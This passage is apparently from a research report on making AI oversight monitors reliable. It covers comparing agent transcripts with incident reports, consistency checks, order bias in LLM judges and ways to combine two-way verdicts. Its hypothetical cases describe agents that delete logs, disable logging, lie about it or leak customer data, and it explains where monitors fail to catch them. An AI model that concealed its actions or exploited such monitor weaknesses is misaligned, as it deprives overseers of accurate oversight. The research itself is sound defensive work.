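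Adding harmless cases to the library, as in SHE, gives the judge counterevidence when a transcript falsely matches an incident. But a harmful transcript may then match a harmless case and go undetected. *LiSA* (2026), which describes a system that adapts safety guards from experience, warns that a single wrongly retrieved memory can cause a privacy leak or lead a guard to allow something unsafe, whereas in ordinary tasks it usually only makes the answer worse.

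### How the direction of the question could change the verdict

The error rate may also depend on how the monitor's prompt relates the incident to the transcript. Asking "Does this incident bear on this transcript?" encourages the monitor to look for shared danger signs. To answer yes to "Is this transcript an instance of this incident?", the monitor must find the incident's defining features in the transcript. For the cover-up, those features might be that the agent deleted logs, switched off logging and denied it.

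| What happens in the transcript | Does the incident bear on it? | Is it an instance of the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes logs to free space and tells the user | Yes, as a reason to check | No |
| The agent deletes logs, switches off logging and denies it | Yes | Yes |
| The agent switches off logging and denies it, but deletes nothing | Yes | No, because one feature is missing |
| The agent corrects a spelling mistake | No | No |

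All of these answers are reasonable, so a judge that answers the two questions differently isn't being inconsistent. But it would be a mistake to treat every "yes" as a sign of misconduct. A monitor that did this using the question about bearing would flag the innocent clean-up, while one using the question about instances would miss the agent that switched off logging and lied about it.

This change in a monitor's verdicts is a hypothesis, and no published experiment seems to have asked a monitor both questions about the same cases. The analogy results give some reason to expect a difference, because the pair people saw first appeared to influence which relation they looked for. The similarity ratings are a reason for doubt, because people gave nearly the same numbers in both directions. But those raters judged the same relation both ways, whereas these two questions have different correct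 answers. A judge that overrates relevance might still answer "yes" to both whenever the two records share enough words.

An experiment would have to separate direction from strictness, because asking for an "instance" changes both. It could keep the strict wording and reverse only the roles, asking first "Does the transcript have every defining feature of the incident?" and then "Does the incident have every defining feature of the transcript?" Suppose the agent in the incident deleted logs, switched off logging and denied it, and the agent in the transcript does all of this and also emails customer data to a competitor. The first answer should be yes and the second no. A monitor that asked only the second question would miss the new agent because that agent did something worse than the one in the incident.

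The experimenter would also need both harmful and harmless transcripts. Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 30% of harmless ones when asked about bearing, but 60% and 5% when asked about instances. The stricter question might have made the judge better at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, or it might only have made it answer "yes" less often, which a higher cutoff on a relevance score could also achieve. The experimenter could find out which by asking for scores instead of yes-or-no answers, setting a cutoff for each question so that 5% of harmless transcripts are flagged, and comparing how many harmful ones are flagged under each.

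## Consistency checks that swap the two items

An experimenter who compares monitors by how many harmful transcripts they catch needs transcripts that people have already labelled. Overseers often have no labels. Perhaps nobody knows whether the agent in a new transcript was hiding something, or whether 8 out of 10 is the right relevance score for an old report. Software testers call this the oracle problem, as the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A tester who can't tell whether one output is right may still know how two outputs should be related, and can check that relationship instead.

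### Finding errors without knowing the answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this approach for AI systems whose decisions people can't grade. The overseer starts with a relation P between inputs that guarantees a relation Q between their true answers:

$$P(x_1,x_2,\dots)\implies Q(y_1,y_2,\dots)$$

The overseer then tests whether the model's answers satisfy Q. If they don't, at least one must be wrong, although the check can't show which. For example, Argentina can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

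In one of their experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. For each suspect, the researchers wrote ten variants with a better or worse criminal record and changed nothing else. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a variant with a worse record. The model is long out of date, but the check is a good example of one that allows the answer to change in only one direction, from granting bail to denying it, as the record gets worse.

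### When the assumed relation is wrong

A violation proves an error only if P guarantees Q. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual review of 967 flagged violations, of which only 62% were real faults. Some of the checks assumed one right answer where there were several. David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a model that answers "singer" one time and "author" the next hasn't made a mistake.

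A check that requires equal relevance scores in both directions has the same flaw. In the invented archive of 1,000 transcripts, finding log deletion raises the probability of sabotage by 15 percentage points, while finding sabotage raises the probability of deletion by 75. A judge that gives these correct numbers fails the check, and a judge can pass only by getting at least one of them wrong. The two changes would be equal only if sabotage and deletion were equally common or unrelated.

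A same-sign check tests only whether the two effects have the same sign. The rules of probability guarantee that they do when the background knowledge is the same in both directions.

| Deletion's effect on sabotage (points) | Sabotage's effect on deletion (points) | Errors | Equal-score check | Same-sign check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +15 | +75 | None | Fails | Passes |
| +15 | +15 | One | Passes | Passes |
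| +15 | −3 | One | Fails | Fails |
| −0.5 | −2.5 | Two | Fails | Passes |

The same-sign check misses two of the three wrong pairs of answers, but it doesn't flag the correct one.

Applying this check to the cover-up report and the disk clean-up transcript takes more care. A judge might reasonably rate the report's relevance to the transcript at 8 and the reverse at 3, and an equal-score check would flag those scores. For a same-sign check, the tester has to replace "relevant" with claims that can be more or less probable, such as "the old agent was hiding something" and "the new agent was hiding something". The tester also has to remove the outcome from the report. If the report states that the old agent lied, a judge that correctly answers "no effect" would fail the check.

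With the outcome removed, suppose the judge answers that concealment by the old agent would make concealment by the new one more likely, but that concealment by the new agent would make it less likely for the old one. At least one of those answers is wrong. (If the connection between the cases is very weak, "slightly more likely" and "no effect" are both defensible, so the tester should ignore differences that small.)

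Entailment and precedent can hold in one direction only, so equal scores are the wrong standard for them too. Under the result model of precedent, two cases with different factors can't each settle the other. An overseer who adopts that model can therefore look for such pairs where the judge answers "yes" in both directions, since at least one of those answers must be wrong. A check like the one on bail would also work. If an old decision requires stopping an agent, it must also require stopping one that did the same things and then lied about them.

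Even a valid check may be easy to pass by luck. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, measure this by the share of all possible answers that satisfy a constraint. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible pairs of answers. Two of the four satisfy a check that requires the same answer to both, and three satisfy a one-way check, in which a yes to the first question requires a yes to the second. The researchers rescale scores so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

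$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

Applying the same formula to pass rates gives 0.8 for a judge that passes 90% of same-answer checks, but only 0.6 for one that passes 90% of one-way checks.

Even without luck, a judge that always answers "more likely" would pass every same-sign check. The overseer can catch it by also asking about the absence of the evidence. If finding a deletion makes sabotage more likely, finding no deletion must make it less likely. In the archive, finding no deletion lowers the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 0.2%.

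### Checks on conditional probabilities

Bayes' rule gives a stronger check, because it constrains the size of the two answers as well as their sign:

$$P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A)$$

The check tests whether P(A | B) × P(B) equals P(B | A) × P(A), since both products should equal the probability that A and B are both true. For sabotage and deletion, 0.16 × 0.05 and 0.80 × 0.01 both equal 0.008, the share of transcripts that show both. The two conditional probabilities can therefore differ and still pass the check. Fluri and colleagues tried it on 51 sets of forecasting questions, and GPT-4's answers strongly violated it in 58.8% of them.

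Their definition of a strong violation works poorly for rare events, though. They counted a violation as strong if the square root of the difference between the two sides was above 0.2. Suppose a judge confuses the two directions and gives 80% for both the probability of sabotage given deletion and the probability of deletion given sabotage. The two sides are then 0.04 and 0.008. The square root of the difference is 0.18, so this doesn't count as a strong violation, even though the judge has overstated the probability of sabotage given deletion fivefold.

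In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use a measure that is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. They treat a model's probabilities as prices for bets and calculate the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add to 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% miss this by 10 points, as do answers of 89% and 1%, but the guaranteed profit is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

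They applied ten checks to eight models' forecasts on questions from prediction markets and news articles. The table gives results for four of them. A failure is a violation at least as bad as the 50% and 60% example. The correlations are between a model's inconsistency and its forecasting error, so a high correlation means the check is a good guide to accuracy.

| Check | What must hold | Failures by o1-mini (market, news) | Correlation with error (market, news) |
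|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | P's probability × Q's probability given P = probability of both | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more probable than Q | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | P's probability = its average over Q being true and false, weighted by their probabilities | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |

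Of the ten checks, the conditional-probability check was the best guide to accuracy on the market questions and close to the best on the news questions. Consistency and accuracy correlate partly because better models tend to do well on both. The researchers also tested only a few models. They ran the check in only one direction, but an overseer can cover the other by also running it with P and Q swapped. A model that passes both checks must satisfy Bayes' rule.

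Paleka and colleagues also needed to judge relevance to build their questions. Combining questions at random would have produced absurd ones, such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows. They therefore had a model score how relevant the questions in each combination were *to one another* and kept the highest-scoring combinations. That wording doesn't specify which question is relevant to which, which was appropriate because they only needed questions that belonged together.

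Newer models do better on at least some of these checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on one-way chains, where, for example, a bitcoin price above $220,000 should be no more probable than one above $200,000. But those outcomes belong to a single event, so a model given them together could easily answer consistently. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly consistent even in Potash's harder test, which used separate chats.

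### Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing

Directional judgments can also be combined into a symmetric one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to detect answers that a model makes up arbitrarily. Their method asks the same question ten times and measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. It puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

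$$-\sum_{\text{groups}} p\,\ln p$$

This score is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and about 0.61 if they split seven to three. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method ranked a right answer as more trustworthy than a wrong one 79% of the time. A version based on exact wording did so 69% of the time.

Requiring entailment in both directions makes the test symmetric, because swapping the answers only changes the order of the two checks. A one-way test would be too generous. But when the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the two-way test put the answers in different groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. The answers differ in meaning, but the difference probably didn't matter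 for that question.

The two-way rule is still used, for example in the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026), but it may not be much better than a symmetric score. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared both with a human's groupings of answers. When a language model judged entailment, the two-way rule agreed with the human on 84% of pairs in one set of questions and 80% in another. Grouping by embeddings agreed on 82% and 79%.

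An oversight team could use the two-way rule to find duplicate incident reports. If each report entails the other, the team can delete either one. If the entailment runs only one way, the team can keep the report that entails the other, because it contains more information. A cosine score can't distinguish these two cases. Long reports may share only some of their claims, so the team would probably have to split them into single claims first, much as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies.

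### Swapping the order of two answers

When a model judge compares two answers to a question, it should prefer the same answer whichever comes first. Swapping the answers is an order reversal, so a check can validly require the same verdict. The failure rates below indicate how much of a measured asymmetry might come from order alone. They don't indicate how often relevance is asymmetric, because measuring that would take a role reversal.

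*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced Sage, a test with 650 questions and six answers to each. Judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. In the hard version, all six answers came from the same model and were close in quality. According to the paper's summary, the top models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The detailed results give 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat. On the easy version, the rates were 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.3% for GPT-5-Chat. People were inconsistent on 33.2% of hard pairs, but different people judged the two orders, so that figure includes disagreement between them.

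Several newer judges are much more consistent. Norman and colleagues measured how often 17 judges changed their verdicts when the two answers were swapped, using JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The average was 17.3%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 2.0% of its verdicts and Claude Opus 4.6 only 2.2%. GPT-5.4 changed 10.5%, and the small model Qwen 3 8B changed 36.7%.

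These rates depend heavily on the set-up. On JudgeBench, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives rates of 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is more than six times the figure from Norman and colleagues. *JEV-as-a-Judge* counts unusable outputs as changed verdicts, which may explain part of the gap. On RewardBench, another set of pairs, Gemini 3 Flash changed only 4.5% of its verdicts.

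Some verdicts change even without a swap. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), rerunning an identical prompt changed about 6% to 8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and 3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But the effect of order is often much larger than this noise. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small judges with no randomness on 100 pairs. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) found a similar gap for models that judge edited images. For one judge, qwen3.5, a swap reversed 60.9% of verdicts and an identical repeat reversed 10.5%.

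The way an experimenter reads the verdict can also distort the result. Some tests save time by looking only at the first word or symbol a judge would produce. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that this shortcut overstated position bias in every condition tested. Qwen 3 judges didn't begin with a verdict for 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model, and forcing one returned whichever answer came first. The shortcut moved measured bias by 42 percentage points but hardly affected accuracy in most conditions, so someone who checked only accuracy wouldn't notice the problem.

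A judge can also have an order bias that never changes its verdict. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2 (the answer in the first position is much better) to −2 (the other is much better), and separates the preference for an answer, q, from the preference for the first position, b:

$$v_{\text{original}}=q+b,\qquad v_{\text{swapped}}=-q+b$$

If a judge gives +2 in the original order and −1 after the swap, it prefers the same answer both times. Solving the equations gives q = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so the judge still favours the first position by half a point, which counting changed verdicts would not reveal.

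Order also matters in legal judgments, which are closer to comparing cases. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes after reading arguments for both sides. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, eight of the models showed a significant bias towards one position. A monitor that reads an incident report and then a transcript could plausibly have the same problem.

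### Consistent but wrong

A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Even when the judges tested by Shaik and colleagues preferred the same answer in both orders, they chose the wrong one on 31% to 40% of pairs. Semantic entropy also can't detect a false answer that a model gives every time.

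Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to agree better with its answers to related questions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several methods of training models to be more consistent. A company that trained its monitor this way would have less reason to trust it when it passed a consistency check, because the monitor might have learned to match its answers without getting better at judging cases. Training on an invalid check, such as one that requires equal relevance scores in both directions, would be worse because it would teach the monitor to make mistakes.

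However, the objection applies only to passed checks. A failed check still proves an error if the check is valid, and many failures can prove a minimum number of errors. For each question, Sage calculates the fewest verdicts that would have to change for a judge's preferences to form a coherent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard questions, this averages about 4.1 of the 30 verdicts, so at least about 14% of them must be wrong.

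Most of that minimum comes from verdicts that changed when the two answers were swapped. Each question has 15 pairs, and the judge was inconsistent on a quarter of them, which accounts for at least 3.75 wrong verdicts per question. The rest depends on the assumption that the six answers have a true ranking from best to worst. If one answer is more accurate, another clearer and a third more complete, that assumption may be false, and a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may not have made a mistake. *TrustJudge*, by Wang, Song and colleagues, found circular or otherwise contradictory preferences in 15.2% of cases when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and how many of those are errors depends on whether the same assumption holds.

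A proven error may also be trivial. If two answers are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the judge prefers. The error matters more when a monitor's verdict on the disk clean-up changes with the order of the documents, because in one order the monitor either flags an innocent agent or lets a guilty one through.

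## What to do when the two directions disagree

If a monitor changes its verdict when only the order of the documents changes, the overseer knows that one verdict is wrong but still has to choose between them. Deciding what to do is harder when the two cases have also swapped roles. People who blame wording and order still see the two answers as rough measurements of the same thing, so they expect that combining them should help. Those who think comparison has a direction believe the answers measure different things and that combining them loses information. On the logical view, the right response depends on the relation being judged, because a contradiction between two cases must hold in both directions, while a precedent doesn't have to.

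### Averages and ties

Averaging is the simplest way to combine two scores. If a judge rates the report's relevance at 8 with the report first and at 6 with the transcript first, the average is 7. This removes the effect of order if the two orders push the score equally far in opposite directions. Averaging over roles is riskier. Scores of 8 and 3 average to 5.5, as do 6 and 5, but only the first pair suggests that the report matters much more to the transcript than the transcript does to the report.

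Kumar and Joshi (2022) object in *Striking a Balance* that averaging masks a model's mistakes without correcting them. They have a point. A judge that overrates relevance because two records share words will probably do so in both orders, and the average will be just as wrong.

For rankings, another option is to treat disagreement as a tie. This rule comes from Pairwise Ranking Prompting. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, gave a model a query and two passages, asked which passage was more relevant, then swapped the passages and asked again. A passage wins if the model picks it both times, and conflicting answers count as a tie. In the most thorough version, the model compares every pair, and passage i scores

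$$s_i=\text{wins}_i+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}_i$$

Comparing every pair of passages in both orders produces a ranking that hardly depends on their initial order. When Qin and colleagues reversed the initial list of 100 passages, nDCG@10 stayed at 0.724. When GPT-3.5 ranked whole lists of passages directly, the same reversal cut nDCG@10 from 0.658 to 0.328. However, comparing every pair of 100 passages in both orders takes 9,900 prompts, while scoring each passage separately takes 100.

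Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RankFusion*, point out that some of these ties are between passages that aren't equally relevant. Suppose a model gives report A a 55% chance of being more relevant than report B when A comes first, but only 10% when A comes second. The verdicts conflict, so the tie rule gives each report half a point. Averaging the probabilities gives A 32.5%, so B wins. When Zeng and colleagues used a rule that picks the same winners as averaging, nDCG@10 rose by between 0.017 and 0.043 for eight of nine models and barely changed for the other.

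Averaging a judge's probabilities from the two directions helps some judges much more than others. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that combining Llama 3.1 8B's two final verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on a set of answer pairs, counting a tie as half right, while averaging its probabilities before taking a verdict gave 73.1%. For GPT-4o, a stronger judge, accuracy rose only from 88.1% to 88.4%. Averaging also made Llama's squared error worse, from 0.240 to 0.265, because it named a winner even when the judgment was uncertain. Averaging is therefore more useful to an overseer who needs a ranking, but one who wants to know when the judge is unsure is better served by a method that allows ties.

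When a judge has made many comparisons, another option is to fit one overall ranking to all of them. *Who can we trust?* (2026) found that this usually worked better than averaging the probabilities directly.

All these methods require asking twice, which may not always be worthwhile. Wu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking*, reranked search results at the bank Capital One by comparing each pair of documents in only one order, with the document the initial search had ranked lower always placed first. They hoped this would offset the model's preference for the first position. The time per query fell from 2.23 to 1.11 seconds, and recall was unchanged to two decimal places on both company datasets. But a monitor that asks only once can't show which of its verdicts depend on order, so an overseer would want to try both orders on a sample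 first.

### Requiring both answers or accepting either

If the judge answers yes or no, the overseer can require a yes in both orders or accept a yes in either. Doctors face the same choice when they have two tests for a disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the nicknames "believe the negative" for requiring both and "believe the positive" for accepting either.

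Suppose that, in each order, the judge labels 5% of irrelevant reports and 80% of relevant ones as relevant, and that its errors in the two orders are independent. Requiring a "relevant" label in both orders reduces false matches to 0.05², or 0.25%, of irrelevant reports, but finds only 0.80², or 64%, of relevant ones. Accepting a "relevant" label in either order finds 1 − 0.20², or 96%, of relevant reports, but raises false matches to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of irrelevant ones, nearly double the rate for a single order.

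Independence is a strong assumption here, because the same model reads the same two texts both times. Let p be the chance of a yes in each order, and ρ the correlation between the two answers among reports that are all relevant or all irrelevant. Then

$$P(\text{both})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p),\qquad P(\text{either})=2p-P(\text{both})$$

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, makes the same correction with a covariance term.

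| Rule | Irrelevant reports called relevant | Relevant reports called relevant |
|---|---|---|
| One order only | 5% | 80% |
| Require both, independent errors | 0.25% | 64% |
| Require both, ρ = 0.5 | 2.6% | 72% |
| Accept either, independent errors | 9.75% | 96% |
| Accept either, ρ = 0.5 | 7.4% | 88% |

As ρ rises, the results of both rules move back towards those for a single order. At ρ = 1 the second answer always repeats the first, so asking again adds no information.

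The monitor that compares 100,000 harmless transcripts a day with ten reports each raises 40,000 daily false alarms. Requiring a positive answer in both orders would cut these to about 2,500 if the errors in the two orders were independent, but only to about 23,000 if ρ were 0.5. Both figures assume that errors on different reports are independent. The small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested often made the same mistake twice. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, makers of medical tests typically don't report how their tests depend on one another. An overseer would likewise have to measure ρ on labelled cases, separately for relevant and irrelevant reports.

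The correlation can also be negative. A judge that always picks whichever of two reports comes first will reverse its verdict every time they are swapped. If a win requires both verdicts to agree, every comparison is then a tie, which at least makes the problem obvious.

Requiring a yes in both directions adds few prompts, because the second question is needed only after the first answer is yes. Of the million daily comparisons in the example, about 50,000 would need a second prompt. Accepting a yes in either direction would require a second prompt after every no, or about 950,000.

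These rules are safe for order reversals, but applying them to role reversals changes what the monitor is testing. Under the result model of precedent, a decision to stop an agent that only deleted logs also settles the case of an agent that deleted logs and denied it, but not the other way around. Accepting a yes in either direction would therefore stop the agent that denied nothing because of a precedent that doesn't cover it. Requiring a yes in both directions would reject valid precedents, because two cases seldom settle each other.

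### Building the behaviour into the model

An engineer can also train a model so that the two answers agree. This approach goes back to models that detect duplicate questions. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) reports that one such model gave about 4.7% of question pairs the opposite label when the two questions switched order.

Kumar and Joshi trained models on each pair in both orders, with a penalty for giving different answers:

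$$\mathcal{L}=\text{error}(X,Y)+\text{error}(Y,X)+\lambda\,D(p_{XY},p_{YX})$$

Here D measures how far apart the model's probabilities are in the two orders, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With the penalty, BERT, a small model from 2018, gave the same label in both orders to 97.7% of pairs from one set of news sentences, up from 91.1%. The researchers then trained the same model further on tasks where direction matters. Its accuracy at deciding whether a sentence answers a question was 71.2%, compared with 87.9% for a model that had never been trained with the penalty. Kumar and Joshi therefore advise against using the penalty before training on directional tasks. A company that used the penalty to teach its monitor to recognise duplicate reports could make the monitor worse at recognising precedents.

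A training set that includes both symmetric and antisymmetric relations might avoid this. *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2025) describes a set of 400,000 examples of 14 relations, collected from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The model must decide whether a statement entails or contradicts its reversal. "Country A borders country B" entails its reversal, while "the station is part of the network" contradicts its reversal, so always giving the same answer doesn't work.

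The language model RoBERTa-Large scored 48.3%, and a version already trained on entailment scored 51.2%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. After training with a distance measure that treats the two sentences differently, accuracy was 100%, and one version needed only 48 examples. That version's score on a general entailment test fell by 5.8%, compared with 11.2% for ordinary training.

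The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the relation alone determines the right answer and a model could succeed by memorising which of the 14 relations are symmetric. Yuan and Vlachos expected high accuracy for a similar reason, and they warn that the wider problem is far from solved. They finished the work in December 2023 using small models that turn text into embeddings, so their results are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would handle an unfamiliar relation such as "settles the case of".

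Instead of relying on training, an engineer can design a model so that a swap must have the right effect. Hallaç and Oğul (2026), in *Pair2Score*, built an essay scorer that gives each essay a number s and compares two essays by subtraction:

$$\Delta(a,b)=s(a)-s(b)=-\Delta(b,a)$$

The comparison is designed so that if essay a beats essay b by 0.7, b must lose to a by 0.7, whatever the model has learned. The researchers used it as a first stage in training a model to grade grammar, vocabulary and syntax. When they chose the best of eight versions separately for each run, the grades agreed with human ones better than an ordinary grader's did in 11 of 15 runs, with an average gain of 0.012 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But choosing the best version after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of version and skill beat the ordinary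 grader on average across runs. These results give little sign that guaranteeing consistency improves accuracy.

The same design would suit a model that decides which of two reports is more relevant to a transcript, because swapping the reports has to reverse the preference. It would be wrong to require a reversal when swapping a report with the transcript, because the report can help a reviewer of the transcript without the transcript harming a reviewer of the report.

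### Training a scorer to ignore order

A judge that scores ten reports in one prompt has more than two possible orders. Frohmann and colleagues, who found that shuffling documents changes which ones pass a cutoff, also measured how far it changes the ranking. They scored the same candidates in ten random orders and compared every two of the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Their measure is

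$$\tau\text{-PSI}=\frac{1-\text{average }\tau}{2}$$

If there are no tied scores, this is the average share of candidate pairs whose order differs between two shuffles. For example, if one shuffle ranks three reports A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, only the order of A and B differs. That is one pair out of three, so the value is 0.33.

To reduce the effect of document order on relevance scores, the researchers trained a scorer to match a teacher model's scores and to give each document the same score in two random orders. The first goal is essential, because without it the scorer learned to give consistent scores that were unrelated to relevance.

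| Scorer | Ranking quality (nDCG@10) | τ-PSI | Overlap of the documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, ordinary training | 0.449 | 0.209 | 0.656 |
| Small model, trained for consistency | 0.459 | 0.083 | 0.835 |
| Small model, untrained, averaged over ten orders | 0.465 | 0.180 | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.4, untrained, one order | 0.468 | not reported | 0.707 |

Training for consistency made the kept documents more stable than averaging over ten orders did, and the trained model needs only one order when it is used. Spreading similar documents across different prompts was not a substitute for this training. It raised the untrained model's ranking quality from 0.370 to 0.422 but hardly changed the overlap, which went from 0.439 to 0.443.

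The training reduces order dependence but doesn't remove it. In a task where a model picks the best and worst of several chatbot responses, the chosen pair still changed between shuffles 66% of the time, compared with 87% after ordinary training. GPT-5.4 did better, at 49%, but nearly half its candidate pairs had tied scores. Breaking those ties by the order in which responses arrived raised its figure to 85%. A monitor's method of breaking ties could therefore matter more than which model it uses.

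This method is attractive for oversight because it swaps the documents with each other and never with the query, so the model doesn't learn that relevance is symmetric. It is unknown whether the gains would carry over to incident reports, although the tests included two legal search collections. An overseer could also avoid the problem by scoring each report in a separate prompt. In the same study, a model trained to do that had a ranking quality of 0.466, about the same as the consistent scorer's. The overseer would still have to check whether the order of the report and the transcript affects the score.

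### Keeping the direction and asking a person

Someone who takes the logical view would first replace "Is the report relevant?" with a question that names the relation, such as support or precedent. They would then use the monitor's answer in the direction that matters, and use the reverse answer only as a check where logic determines how the two should relate. This keeps information that averaging the answers would discard. It assumes that the overseer knows which relation matters and that people have time to review the cases where the answers conflict.

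The main difficulty is the time reviewers need to check the disagreements. With a 5% error rate and independent errors, the two orders would disagree on 9.5% of comparisons between harmless transcripts and irrelevant reports, or 95,000 of the million a day. If the correlation ρ between errors were 0.5, disagreements would fall to 47,500, but comparisons where both answers are wrong would rise from 2,500 to about 26,000. Reviewers would have fewer cases to check, but more mistakes would go undetected because the two answers agree. Reviewers should therefore also see a random sample of the cases where the answers agree.

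*Pair Difficulty Matters* suggests a way to choose among the disagreements. It uses a standard model in which the chance that A beats B depends on the gap Δ between their strengths:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a gap of 0.2, A should win 55% of the time, so a changed verdict is unremarkable. With a gap of 3, A should win 95% of the time, so a changed verdict is strong evidence that the judge erred. The same reasoning applies to relevance scores with a cutoff of 7. A report that scores 7.1 in one order and 6.9 in the other is a close call, while one that scores 9 and 3 suggests a problem with the judge. Close calls still deserve a person's attention if the possible harm is serious.

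*BayesJudge* (2026) describes a statistical model that separates two causes of conflict by estimating how ambiguous each comparison is and how strongly each judge favours a position. An overseer could use these estimates to send ambiguous cases to reviewers and biased judges back to the engineers.

### Which remedy for which task

| Task | If changing the order changes the answer | If swapping the roles changes the answer |
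|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate reports | Average, or train the model to give the same answer | Treat the reports as different; if one entails the other, keep the one with more information |
| Weighing evidence | Average within each direction | Keep both sizes; send opposite signs to a person |
| Applying precedents | Send it to a person | Use only the answer about whether the old case settles the new one |
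| Ranking reports for one transcript | Average the probabilities, or train for consistency | Ignore the reverse, because the transcript is always the query |

Building symmetry into a model works best for detecting duplicates, because the correct answer doesn't depend on direction. Training takes more work at the start but adds none per comparison, which matters when a company checks every new report against a thousand old ones. But an auditor can inspect only the trained model's answers. With averaging, the auditor can also see both original scores, as long as the company stores them.

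Precedents justify the most human time, because a wrong answer can stop an innocent agent or let a harmful one continue, and there should be far fewer of them. A search may return ten reports for a transcript, but perhaps only one contains a decision that could settle it. Asking about that report in both orders takes one extra prompt, and if the answers disagree, a reviewer can compare the two lists of factors.
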